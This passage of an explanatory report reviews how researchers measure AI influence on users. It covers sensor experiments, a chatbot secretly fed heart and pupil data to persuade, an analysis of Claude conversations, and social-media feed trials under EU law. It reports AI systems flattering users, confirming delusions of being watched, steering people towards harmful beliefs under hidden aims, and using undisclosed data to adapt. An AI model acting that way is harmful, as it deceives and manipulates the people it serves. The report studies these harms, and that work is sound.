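Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, recorded EEG, pulse and skin conductance while 23 university students and staff talked to an animated woman on a screen. Each participant discussed emotional photographs with two versions of her. The neutral version gave neutral replies and showed no expression while the participant spoke. The empathetic version estimated the participant's emotion from the three signals and mirrored it in the woman's face and choice of reply. Both versions used scripted replies, not a language model.

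Thirteen of the 14 measures of heart-rate variability were significantly higher with the empathetic version, and skin-conductance responses were larger. None of the EEG measures differed significantly, which Saffaryazdi and colleagues attribute partly to electrical noise from talking. Both conversations also involved listening, remembering and choosing words, which could have hidden a subtle difference, so the EEG result doesn't show that people's brains responded to the two versions in the same way.

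The 13 heart measures are mostly different summaries of the same gaps between heartbeats, so they are much weaker evidence than 13 separate findings would be. Saffaryazdi and colleagues interpret the higher heart-rate variability as better control of emotions and the stronger skin conductance response as greater engagement. But some participants said the empathetic version made them nervous, and one called it "realistic but weird". Nervousness could have raised skin conductance, and a change in how much people talked could have altered their breathing and therefore their heart-rate variability.

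The signals revealed little about whether people felt good or bad. Using all three signals, the system's guesses matched participants' reports of high or low arousal 69 per cent of the time, but their reports of positive or negative feeling only 57 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time if both answers were equally common. If participants had reported positive feelings in 60 per cent of the conversations, always guessing "positive" would have been right more often than the system was.

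Participants reported more rapport with the empathetic version and rated it as more empathetic. The experiment can't show that reading their bodily signals caused this, because the neutral version also lacked facial expressions and warm replies. A third version with facial expressions and warm replies but no access to the signals would have shown whether the sensors added anything.

### A chatbot that secretly received the signals

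The sensors in that study both controlled the agent and measured its effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used them only to inform the persuader, testing whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it receives data about a person's body. The researchers measured the result with ordinary ratings, so their findings don't show that pulse or pupil data can reveal whether someone has changed their mind.

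Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations of 6 to 8 minutes each with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they could not see any difference between the two setups. They learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

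| | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness rating before participants knew (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot | 25 of 47 conversations | 12 of 46 |
| Opinion moved away | 6 | 6 |
| Opinion stayed the same | 16 | 28 |
| Average share of replies containing a question | 68% | 92% |

The difference in persuasiveness before people knew about the sensing was 1.42 points (95 per cent interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals. The evidence for this effect is much weaker, because its interval (0.06 to 1.07) almost reaches zero.

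Regression to the mean probably explains some of the movement towards the chatbot, because participants chose topics on which they had a clear position. But it should affect both kinds of conversation about equally, so it can't easily explain the difference between 25 and 12.

That difference doesn't show that the model read people's emotions correctly. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the data and the instructions, but in only 38 with the instructions alone and 7 with the data alone. The data clearly changed what the model wrote, but another person's heart rate might have changed it just as much. Giving the model the wrong participant's data in some conversations would test this.

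The change in style may also explain the result. When the chatbot had the signals, it made more statements and asked fewer questions. If this made it persuasive, a developer could get the same effect without sensors by telling the model to ask fewer questions.

Participants seem to have had trouble noticing the adaptation even after they knew about it. One said she "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". This evidence comes only from interviews, as the researchers didn't formally test detection. They could have asked participants to guess which conversations used their signals, then compared their accuracy with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

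After people learned about the sensing, persuasiveness ratings fell by about 1.6 points, and the advantage of having the signals shrank to 0.33. There was no matching fall in how far opinions moved. People may have become more critical of the chatbot while remaining just as open to its influence, which would make disclosure a weak protection. But they always learned about the sensing halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in how far opinions moved.

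### What sensors can add

The best reason to use sensors is that they can show when a reaction happens. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline in the fourth minute of a conversation. A questionnaire at the end can't show whether the deadline or something else upset people. If the researcher includes the deadline in a random half of the conversations, and skin conductance jumps two seconds after it appears, she can trace the reaction to a single sentence. Heart-rate variability would be too slow for this, because the empathetic-agent study needed 20 seconds of pulse data for each estimate, enough time to read several sentences.

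Sensors also don't require people to describe their feelings, so Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that they could help people who find this difficult, including some autistic people. A participant who wants to please the researcher can easily change her rating on a slider but has little control over her pupils. A sensor doesn't suggest a feeling to her, as a weekly question about sadness might. But it can remind her that she is being watched, which alone may raise her pulse.

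The strongest evidence comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. *Harnessing Neuroimaging to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities in Chronic Disease* describes studies in which brain responses to health messages predicted changes in behaviour that people's own reports did not. In one, *Neural Activity During Health Messaging Predicts Reductions in Smoking Above and Beyond Self-Report* (2011), Emily Falk and colleagues scanned 28 heavy smokers while they watched adverts about quitting. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, helped predict how much less they smoked a month later. The researchers checked the reduction by measuring carbon monoxide in the smokers' breath.

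Falk and colleagues then tried to predict the behaviour of people they hadn't scanned. In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), smokers watched ads from three television campaigns for a helpline. Ranking the campaigns by the smokers' brain activity gave the same order as ranking them by the increase in calls to the helpline, while ranking them by the smokers' opinions did not. However, three campaigns can appear in only six orders, so a random ranking would be right one time in six.

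*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger analysis, supports the general idea. It pooled raw data from 16 brain-imaging datasets, with 572 participants and 739 messages about health, politics and products. The results, both for the people scanned and for larger groups who saw the same messages elsewhere, fit theories in which people respond to messages that promise a reward or seem socially relevant. The results were stronger in some contexts than in others, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*.

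These predictions don't depend on reverse inference, because a researcher can use brain activity to forecast who will smoke less without knowing what anyone was thinking. *Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value is linked to the malleability of human behavior* suggests that people change when their brains treat a message as valuable. That is plausible, but it does infer a mental process from brain activity. Brain imaging is therefore more useful for predicting what people will do than for proving that a message changed a belief.

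### Small samples and private data

Most of these studies are small. In a sample of 28 people, a correlation of 0.5 between brain activity and later behaviour has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.74. Published effects may also be too large. Siegel and colleagues estimated that, if publication bias were severe, the true average bodily effects would be 26 to 53 per cent smaller than the published ones, depending on the emotion. Pooling 16 imaging datasets reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that all the original studies share.

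Repeated functional MRI scans of the same person often give different results. In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (2020), Maxwell Elliott and colleagues found an average reliability of about 0.40 for these measures. At that level, a true correlation of 0.5 with a perfectly measured behaviour would appear as about 0.32. Like individual change scores, such scans are a poor way to decide which people an AI has influenced.

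Researchers can also clean and analyse the data in many ways. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave the same scans to 70 teams, who reached conflicting conclusions about several of the nine hypotheses. Researchers have a similarly wide choice with heart and skin signals, including the 14 measures of heart-rate variability. They can limit the problem by naming one main measure before they collect data.

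Almost none of the brain-imaging evidence involves conversations with AI. People in a scanner usually lie still and watch a finished advert, whereas chatbot users type or talk, and each conversation is different. EEG caps and headsets allow more natural conversation, but talking and moving disturb the recording.

These recordings also create privacy risks that a questionnaire doesn't. Participants can't choose which reactions a sensor records the way they can choose which questions to answer, and a heart trace may reveal a medical condition unrelated to the study. Saffaryazdi and colleagues published a dataset from their experiment that includes video of participants' faces, which is hard to make anonymous.

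*Sensed but Not Told* raises a more specific concern, that a company could use signals collected to measure influence to make its chatbot more persuasive. Wei and colleagues propose that systems show users whenever a model is receiving their bodily data, and let them turn this off without losing the service. Turning it off should remove both the data and the instructions to adapt. They also want companies to log which signals a model received, when, and what instructions it had for using them. An outside investigator would need this log because neither the conversation nor the user's memory of it would reliably show that the model had the data.

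## Logs and field experiments on deployed systems

Sensor studies need volunteers to wear the equipment, but the companies that run chatbots and social networks already have records of millions of people using their products in ordinary life.

### What a log contains and lacks

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her partner is treating her badly. The chatbot calls him manipulative and drafts a message ending the relationship. She replies "perfect", gives the conversation a thumbs-up and closes the app. The company's log contains every message, the time she spent, the thumbs-up and the date of her next visit, if any.

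When a woman asks a chatbot for advice about her partner and help writing him a message, the company's log doesn't show what she thought of him that morning unless she mentioned it. It also doesn't show whether she sent the message or how she felt about it a month later. There is no comparison group, so even if she left him that week, she might have done so without the advice. If she never returns, the company can't tell whether she got what she needed or regretted asking.

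Collecting more logs of this kind does not supply the information they lack. Barrier-to-Exit, the measure of readers' changing tastes described earlier, had this problem even though it used 20 years of Amazon ratings.

### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

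Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In *reality distortion*, a chatbot leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. In *value judgement distortion*, she knows the facts, but the chatbot presses her into putting economic needs first, against her own values. In *action distortion*, her beliefs and values stay the same, but the public comment she asks the chatbot to write doesn't express her position.

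A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild potential for reality distortion, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had happened.

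| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Less common, but above 0.01% | None found |
| Action | Less common, but above 0.01% | 0.018% |

The rates varied widely by subject. Potential was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and below 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all use.

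Reality distortion potential usually came from Claude agreeing with users, and rarely from it inventing facts. In one group of conversations, people described coincidences and technical glitches as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

### How far to trust the ratings

Over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that people hadn't rated severe.

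Small errors also matter more when events are rare, as with the anxiety signal in the section on sensors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They found, for example, that a rating meant to detect people who submit to the AI as an authority also picked up people who made the AI call *them* "Master".

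Even a correct rating doesn't show that Claude influenced anyone. A man who says that intelligence agencies are following him probably believed it before he opened the app. Claude's agreement may have made him more certain or made no difference. When Claude calls someone's partner abusive, it has only that person's account, but it may be right.

The researchers say their figures for distortions that actually happened are probably lower bounds, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the figures are lower bounds only if missed cases outnumber false alarms, including cases where the user already held the belief that Claude supposedly gave them.

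### Why the study found no distorted values

The method could detect false beliefs and regretted actions much more easily than distorted values. If a user cancels subscriptions or ends a relationship because of a conspiracy theory, a reader can recognise the false belief even though the user doesn't. Most of the people in the reality distortion cases still believed what they had said. In the action distortion cases, people often complained about messages Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

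A value judgement can't be checked against outside facts in this way. Only the woman with the difficult partner can say that "he deserves to be left" was Claude's judgement and not hers. The method counts her case only if she realises this and tells Claude in the same conversation. The autocomplete experiments showed that people often don't notice when an AI has influenced them. Sharma and colleagues compare such unnoticed influence to losing oneself in a relationship and recognising it only years later, and they don't treat the lack of detected cases as evidence that there were none.

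A rough calculation supports them. When a sample of n conversations contains no cases, the rate of detectable cases is probably below 3/n, which here is 2 per million. But if only one affected person in 1,000 recognises the problem and mentions it before the conversation ends, the true rate could be as high as 2 per 1,000, more than twice the rate of severe reality distortion potential.

The same method did flag some realised value distortion in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who give feedback may be more likely to voice regret, which would make these cases easier to find. Conversations with realised value or action distortion received far fewer thumbs-ups than average, while those in which people had adopted false beliefs received more. A company that relied on approval ratings would therefore notice the harms that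 users resent, but could end up training its chatbot to cause harms they don't recognise.

The feedback data, which covered a longer period, showed that the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to these models. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Growth in personal topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Anthropic could test the effect of a new model by giving it to a random half of users for a few weeks while the rest keep the old one.

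### Can a model predict who changed their mind?

Companies could measure influence without surveys if a language model could estimate from a conversation how much the user's beliefs had changed. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States.

Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again. In most groups, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was either helpful or harmful, such as encouraging risky investments. When it tried to steer people towards a harmful belief, they had about twice the odds of moving that way.

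The researchers gave four language models each conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. Participants' ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, but some rose and others fell, so the average rating rose by only 3.3 points. The last row of the table shows the result of always predicting no change.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | Average error, in points | Predicted average change (actual: 3.3) |
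|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Always "no change" | None | 15.7 | 0 |

Only GPT-4o clearly beat a program that always predicts no change on average error. The models did slightly better against it on root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, with errors of 20 to 22 points compared with the program's 22.6 or so. Giving the models people's personality scores and other personal details made little consistent difference.

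Shen and colleagues interpret the correlations as evidence that the conversations contain useful information about belief change. That may be true, but the models also knew each person's first rating, which is informative by itself because high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. If the two ratings have the same spread and a correlation of r, the correlation between the first rating and the change is

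−√((1 − r) / 2)

With r at 0.75, as in the earlier examples, this is −0.35, so a model could achieve a correlation of about 0.35 without reading the conversation. The researchers tested the models with and without personal details, but the important comparison would be with and without the conversation.

However, nobody could predict these changes perfectly, because individual change scores contain so much random error. At the reliability of 0.40 calculated earlier, even a perfect prediction of people's true changes would correlate only √0.40, or 0.63, with the measured ones. A correlation of 0.46 looks stronger when the maximum is 0.63 rather than 1.

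Programs that look for manipulative language did much worse. The researchers tried prompts from four earlier projects, and almost all the resulting scores were unrelated to how far people's ratings moved. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of 0.14. This agrees with the Google DeepMind experiments, in which the number of manipulative cues poorly predicted a model's influence. The test was hard, though, because it counted a move away from the AI's position the same as an equal move towards it.

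These results don't support replacing surveys with transcript analysis. A company using Llama would have overstated the average belief change by 85 per cent, while one using GPT-4o would have understated it by about 40 per cent. Llama also overestimated belief change more when the chatbot had a harmful aim, which would distort a safety researcher's comparison of chatbots with and without harmful aims. A constant bias would matter less in such a comparison because it would affect both chatbots equally.

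All four models are old, and newer ones may be more accurate, but they would still have to infer private opinions from what people choose to type. The participants also took part in only one paid session, with no follow-up, so a model trained on their data would learn to predict what people say immediately after a conversation, not what they believe a month later.

### Judging mood by counting words

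Researchers tried to infer mood from text long before chatbots. In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014), and many people objected that the users had not knowingly agreed to take part.

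Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. A program labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were about 0.02 standard deviations or smaller.

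Random assignment shows that the feed affected people's words. The researchers concluded that emotions had spread from one user to another, but that conclusion holds only if people's words matched their feelings. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may decide not to post about her holiday, even though she feels as cheerful as before. A simple word count also treats "I'm not happy" as positive.

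Ethan Kross and colleagues later checked word counts against what people said they felt in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into People's Subjective Experience of Emotion?* (2019). In four studies, young adults reported their feelings several times a day. These reports didn't predict the emotional words participants used on Facebook, and the words didn't predict the reports. But when human judges rated how emotional the same posts were, their ratings did predict how participants felt. The posts therefore contained information about mood that the word counts didn't capture.

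Jessie Sun and colleagues found a similar result for speech. In *The Language of Well-Being* (2020), 185 people wore a device that recorded snippets of their conversations for a week, and reported their emotions four times a day. Their use of positive and negative words was not significantly related to the emotions they reported.

Averaging over many people doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Estimating Geographic Subjective Well-Being from Twitter* (2020), Kokil Jaidka and colleagues compared 1.5 billion tweets with telephone surveys about well-being in 1,208 American counties. Word lists gave inconsistent results, partly because people in different places use the same words differently. Removing as few as three very common words noticeably improved the estimates. Methods that learned from data which words went with well-being did best, with correlations of up to 0.64 with the survey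 results.

A modern language model can read a whole post, as the human judges did, so it may estimate mood better than a word list can. But a company would still need to check the model's estimates against people's own reports. It would need to do this separately for chatbot conversations, because people write differently when they want help with a tax form than when they post for their friends.

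### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

A *field experiment* changes a product for a randomly chosen group of the people already using it. Researchers can measure how people's use changed from the platform's records and survey them to find out whether their opinions did.

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). They studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. An algorithm normally chose and ordered the posts these people saw. For three months, a random group instead got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first.

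People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. The researchers still found no significant effect on political polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

In a related experiment, *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. A third study, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (2023), removed posts that other people had shared. Users saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions didn't change significantly.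 Since knowledge is a form of belief, the title's claim about beliefs is slightly too strong.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that the Meta comparison of algorithmic and chronological feeds tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it. Anyone who looked only at the 2020 experiments might therefore be too quick to conclude that feed algorithms have little effect on political opinions.

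In summer 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited American users without X's help and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest had used the chronological one, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

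Turning on X's algorithmic feed increased people's engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations and made their political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. Their feelings towards the two parties, their own party loyalty and their well-being didn't change.

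Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The difference between the effects of turning it on and turning it off is unlikely to be chance. If the effects were equal and opposite, the estimates for political opinions should add up to zero, but they add up to 0.14, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.24.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow are part of the reason. X's algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who turned it on began following more accounts run by conservative activists. People who later turn the algorithm off will still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow.

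The researchers checked this by looking at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm. This shows that the algorithm can still influence a person's feed after it is turned off. The result doesn't show that the followed accounts changed people's opinions, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed.

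The two groups of users may also have already been different. People had to opt in to the chronological feed, and those who did were older and more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but it couldn't account for unmeasured traits, such as how much users wanted to control what they saw.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Hancock, a researcher on the 2014 Facebook study, later worked on an experiment that asked people about their emotions directly. For that experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer before the 2024 election. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds, so this experiment didn't need X's cooperation either.

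A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these made up about a tenth of what people saw. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving such posts far down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

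The researchers asked how warmly people felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100. In a survey the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). These intervals barely exclude zero, but short surveys placed in the feed showed similar effects of 3.2 and 2.6 degrees.

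In the in-feed surveys, participants also rated their emotions at that moment. Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4, and seeing more had about the opposite effect. Calm and excitement didn't change. The survey after the experiment showed no significant effects on any emotion. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the effects were short-lived, which is likely. But the final survey also measured emotions differently. Participants reported how often social media had produced each emotion over the past week, with only five possible answers, and some may have forgotten brief moments of anger.

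None of this would have shown up in usage logs, because time on X, likes, reposts and replies did not change significantly in either experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The researchers say the change in warmth equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison gives a sense of the size of the change, but it doesn't mean that a week of calmer posts undoes three years of polarisation. Nobody measured whether the extra warmth lasted more than a day.

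### Why the experiments disagree

| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 | X, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the feed | Algorithm turned off | Algorithm turned on or off | Hostile political posts moved down or added |
| Length | Three months | About seven weeks | Seven days |
| Effect on use | Large fall in time spent | Rose when turned on | None detected |
| Opinions on issues | None detected | More conservative when turned on | Not a main outcome |
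| Feelings about the other party | None detected | None detected | 2 to 3 degrees warmer or colder |
| Mood or well-being | Not a main outcome | None detected | Anger and sadness changed briefly |

The first column covers only the comparison of algorithmic and chronological feeds. This trial found no effects on opinions, which can't be because it was too short, since it lasted the longest.

People's earlier exposure to the algorithm better explains the Meta result. Facebook and Instagram users had used the algorithm for years by 2020, so they may already have followed the accounts and formed the opinions it encouraged. The 2023 X experiment also found no effect on opinions when people turned the algorithm off, which makes the Meta result much less surprising. Leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which may be why deactivation experiments have sometimes found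 political effects.

The treatments also differed in how precisely they targeted content. A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it increased political and untrustworthy content but reduced incivility, and the effects of these changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostile political content, so there were fewer effects that could offset each other.

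The choice of outcome matters too. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the 2023 study's authors works, suggests that opinions about current issues may shift within weeks while party identity takes much longer. That fits the 2023 results. But feelings towards the other party can't be completely fixed, since a week of rearranged posts changed them in 2024. If warmth ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, the 2024 effects were roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The 2023 estimate for turning the algorithm on, which combined party loyalty with feelings about the parties, has an interval of about −0.04 to 0.03. An effect as large as the one in 2024 would probably have shown up, so the difference in content is a more likely explanation for the different results than a lack of precision.

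The platforms also differed. X in 2023 had a new owner and an algorithm that favoured conservative posts, while Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures made Facebook's algorithm unusually good at limiting untrustworthy news during the experiment. The Meta results may therefore be weak evidence about the algorithm people had before or after.

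A platform could test the explanation based on earlier exposure by randomly assigning new users, who don't yet follow anyone, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. After a few months, it could switch a random half of each group to the other feed and survey everyone again. If the accounts people follow preserve the algorithm's influence, people who switch from the algorithmic feed should keep the opinions it encouraged, unless the platform also resets the list of accounts they follow.

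## Combining instruments in an audit

An *influence audit* is a planned test of whether an AI system changes its users' mental states or actions. A developer, regulator or outsider can run one. The rules partly determine what the auditor has to show, and European rules currently cover manipulation by AI most extensively.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, applies to AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of individuals or groups "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people take a decision "they would not have otherwise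 taken". The ban applies only if this "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone "significant harm".

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action under it, so no cases yet showed how much evidence is enough.

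The best guide is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which isn't legally binding. Under the guidelines, all the conditions must hold at once, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The company need not have intended any of this. The effects need not have happened yet, if scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life impact suggest that they are likely. An experiment with volunteers could therefore count as evidence before any user has complained.

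Authorities would normally consider how the system affects an average member of the group it targets, which is close to what a treatment effect measures. If a system tailors its manipulation to each user, they may instead consider how it affects particular individuals, and an experiment reveals much less about those effects.

Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts. Brief and reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. The Commission accepts that psychological harm is harder to measure and may build up over time. An auditor who surveys people only once, straight after a conversation, would therefore miss much of what matters under the law.

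A second set of rules, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), covers beliefs explicitly. It defines harmful manipulation as a risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign up to the chapter must always assess manipulation and three other risks.

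The code also sets standards for the tests. Companies can show that a result is sound by using large enough samples, reporting statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and ruling out other explanations. They can show that the result applies outside the test by documenting how the test differs from real use.

### Should the law cover preferences?

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) object in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a ban based on behaviour leaves a loophole. An AI system could change people's preferences now and affect their actions only much later, escaping the ban in the meantime. This could have happened to the two news readers described earlier, who behaved identically until an update gave them a new choice. They propose also banning systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. Their comments were on a 2023 draft, but the final Act still refers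 only to behaviour.

The Commission's guidelines close part of the loophole. They treat damage to how people form opinions and beliefs as part of the impairment, and they don't require the harm to appear by a set time. An authority could therefore act before anyone had behaved differently. But it would still have to explain what harmful behaviour was likely to follow, which is difficult if the only evidence is that people's tastes have changed.

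A behavioural test is worth keeping, partly because a payment or signature leaves a record that both a company and a regulator can check, while evidence of a belief usually comes from someone's answer to a question. A checkable record matters when the fine could be 7 per cent of turnover and, under the guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. Another reason is that changing people's minds, as teachers and campaigners do every day, is usually lawful. The guidelines exempt persuasion that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide.

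The argument about lawful persuasion is weaker than it looks, because a behavioural test can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation either. An honest charity appeal also changes behaviour, but it is lawful because it doesn't use manipulative techniques, and it would still be lawful if the Act covered preferences.

The argument about proof is better, but a record of an action doesn't prove everything the Act requires. If a man bought a useless supplement after talking to a chatbot, the receipt doesn't show whether he would have bought it anyway. A regulator deciding on a fine has reason to insist on evidence about behaviour, but an auditor looking for early signs of harm should also measure beliefs and preferences.

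### What developers measure

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a danger level for manipulation to its rules for handling severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The company still described the level as exploratory in March 2026, when it announced the research on Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2026). The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

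The study by Akbulut and colleagues, whose results appear in the section on opinions and actions, is the most complete published example of a developer's test because it measured both beliefs and actions. They counted outcomes much milder than the "significant harm" in the AI Act because it would be unethical to cause serious harm in an experiment. They argue that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. But they took all their measurements in one session, so the test can't show whether any change lasted.

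OpenAI used to track persuasion as a severe risk. For the system card of GPT-4o (2024), which describes the model's safety tests, it surveyed more than 3,800 people about their political opinions after they heard AI audio clips or talked to the model. A week later, almost no effect remained. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

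Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) compared people's agreement with claims before and after they read arguments by an AI or a person. In October 2024, the company left persuasion out of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the risk was not yet well enough understood. In more recent tests, such as those in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (2025), AI models rate conversations for flattery, deception and encouragement of delusions. These ratings, like those in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, describe what Claude writes and don't measure whether anyone changed.

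xAI also lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The companies' results are hard to compare, because a score for manipulative text, a change in opinion and a donation answer different questions.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each instrument

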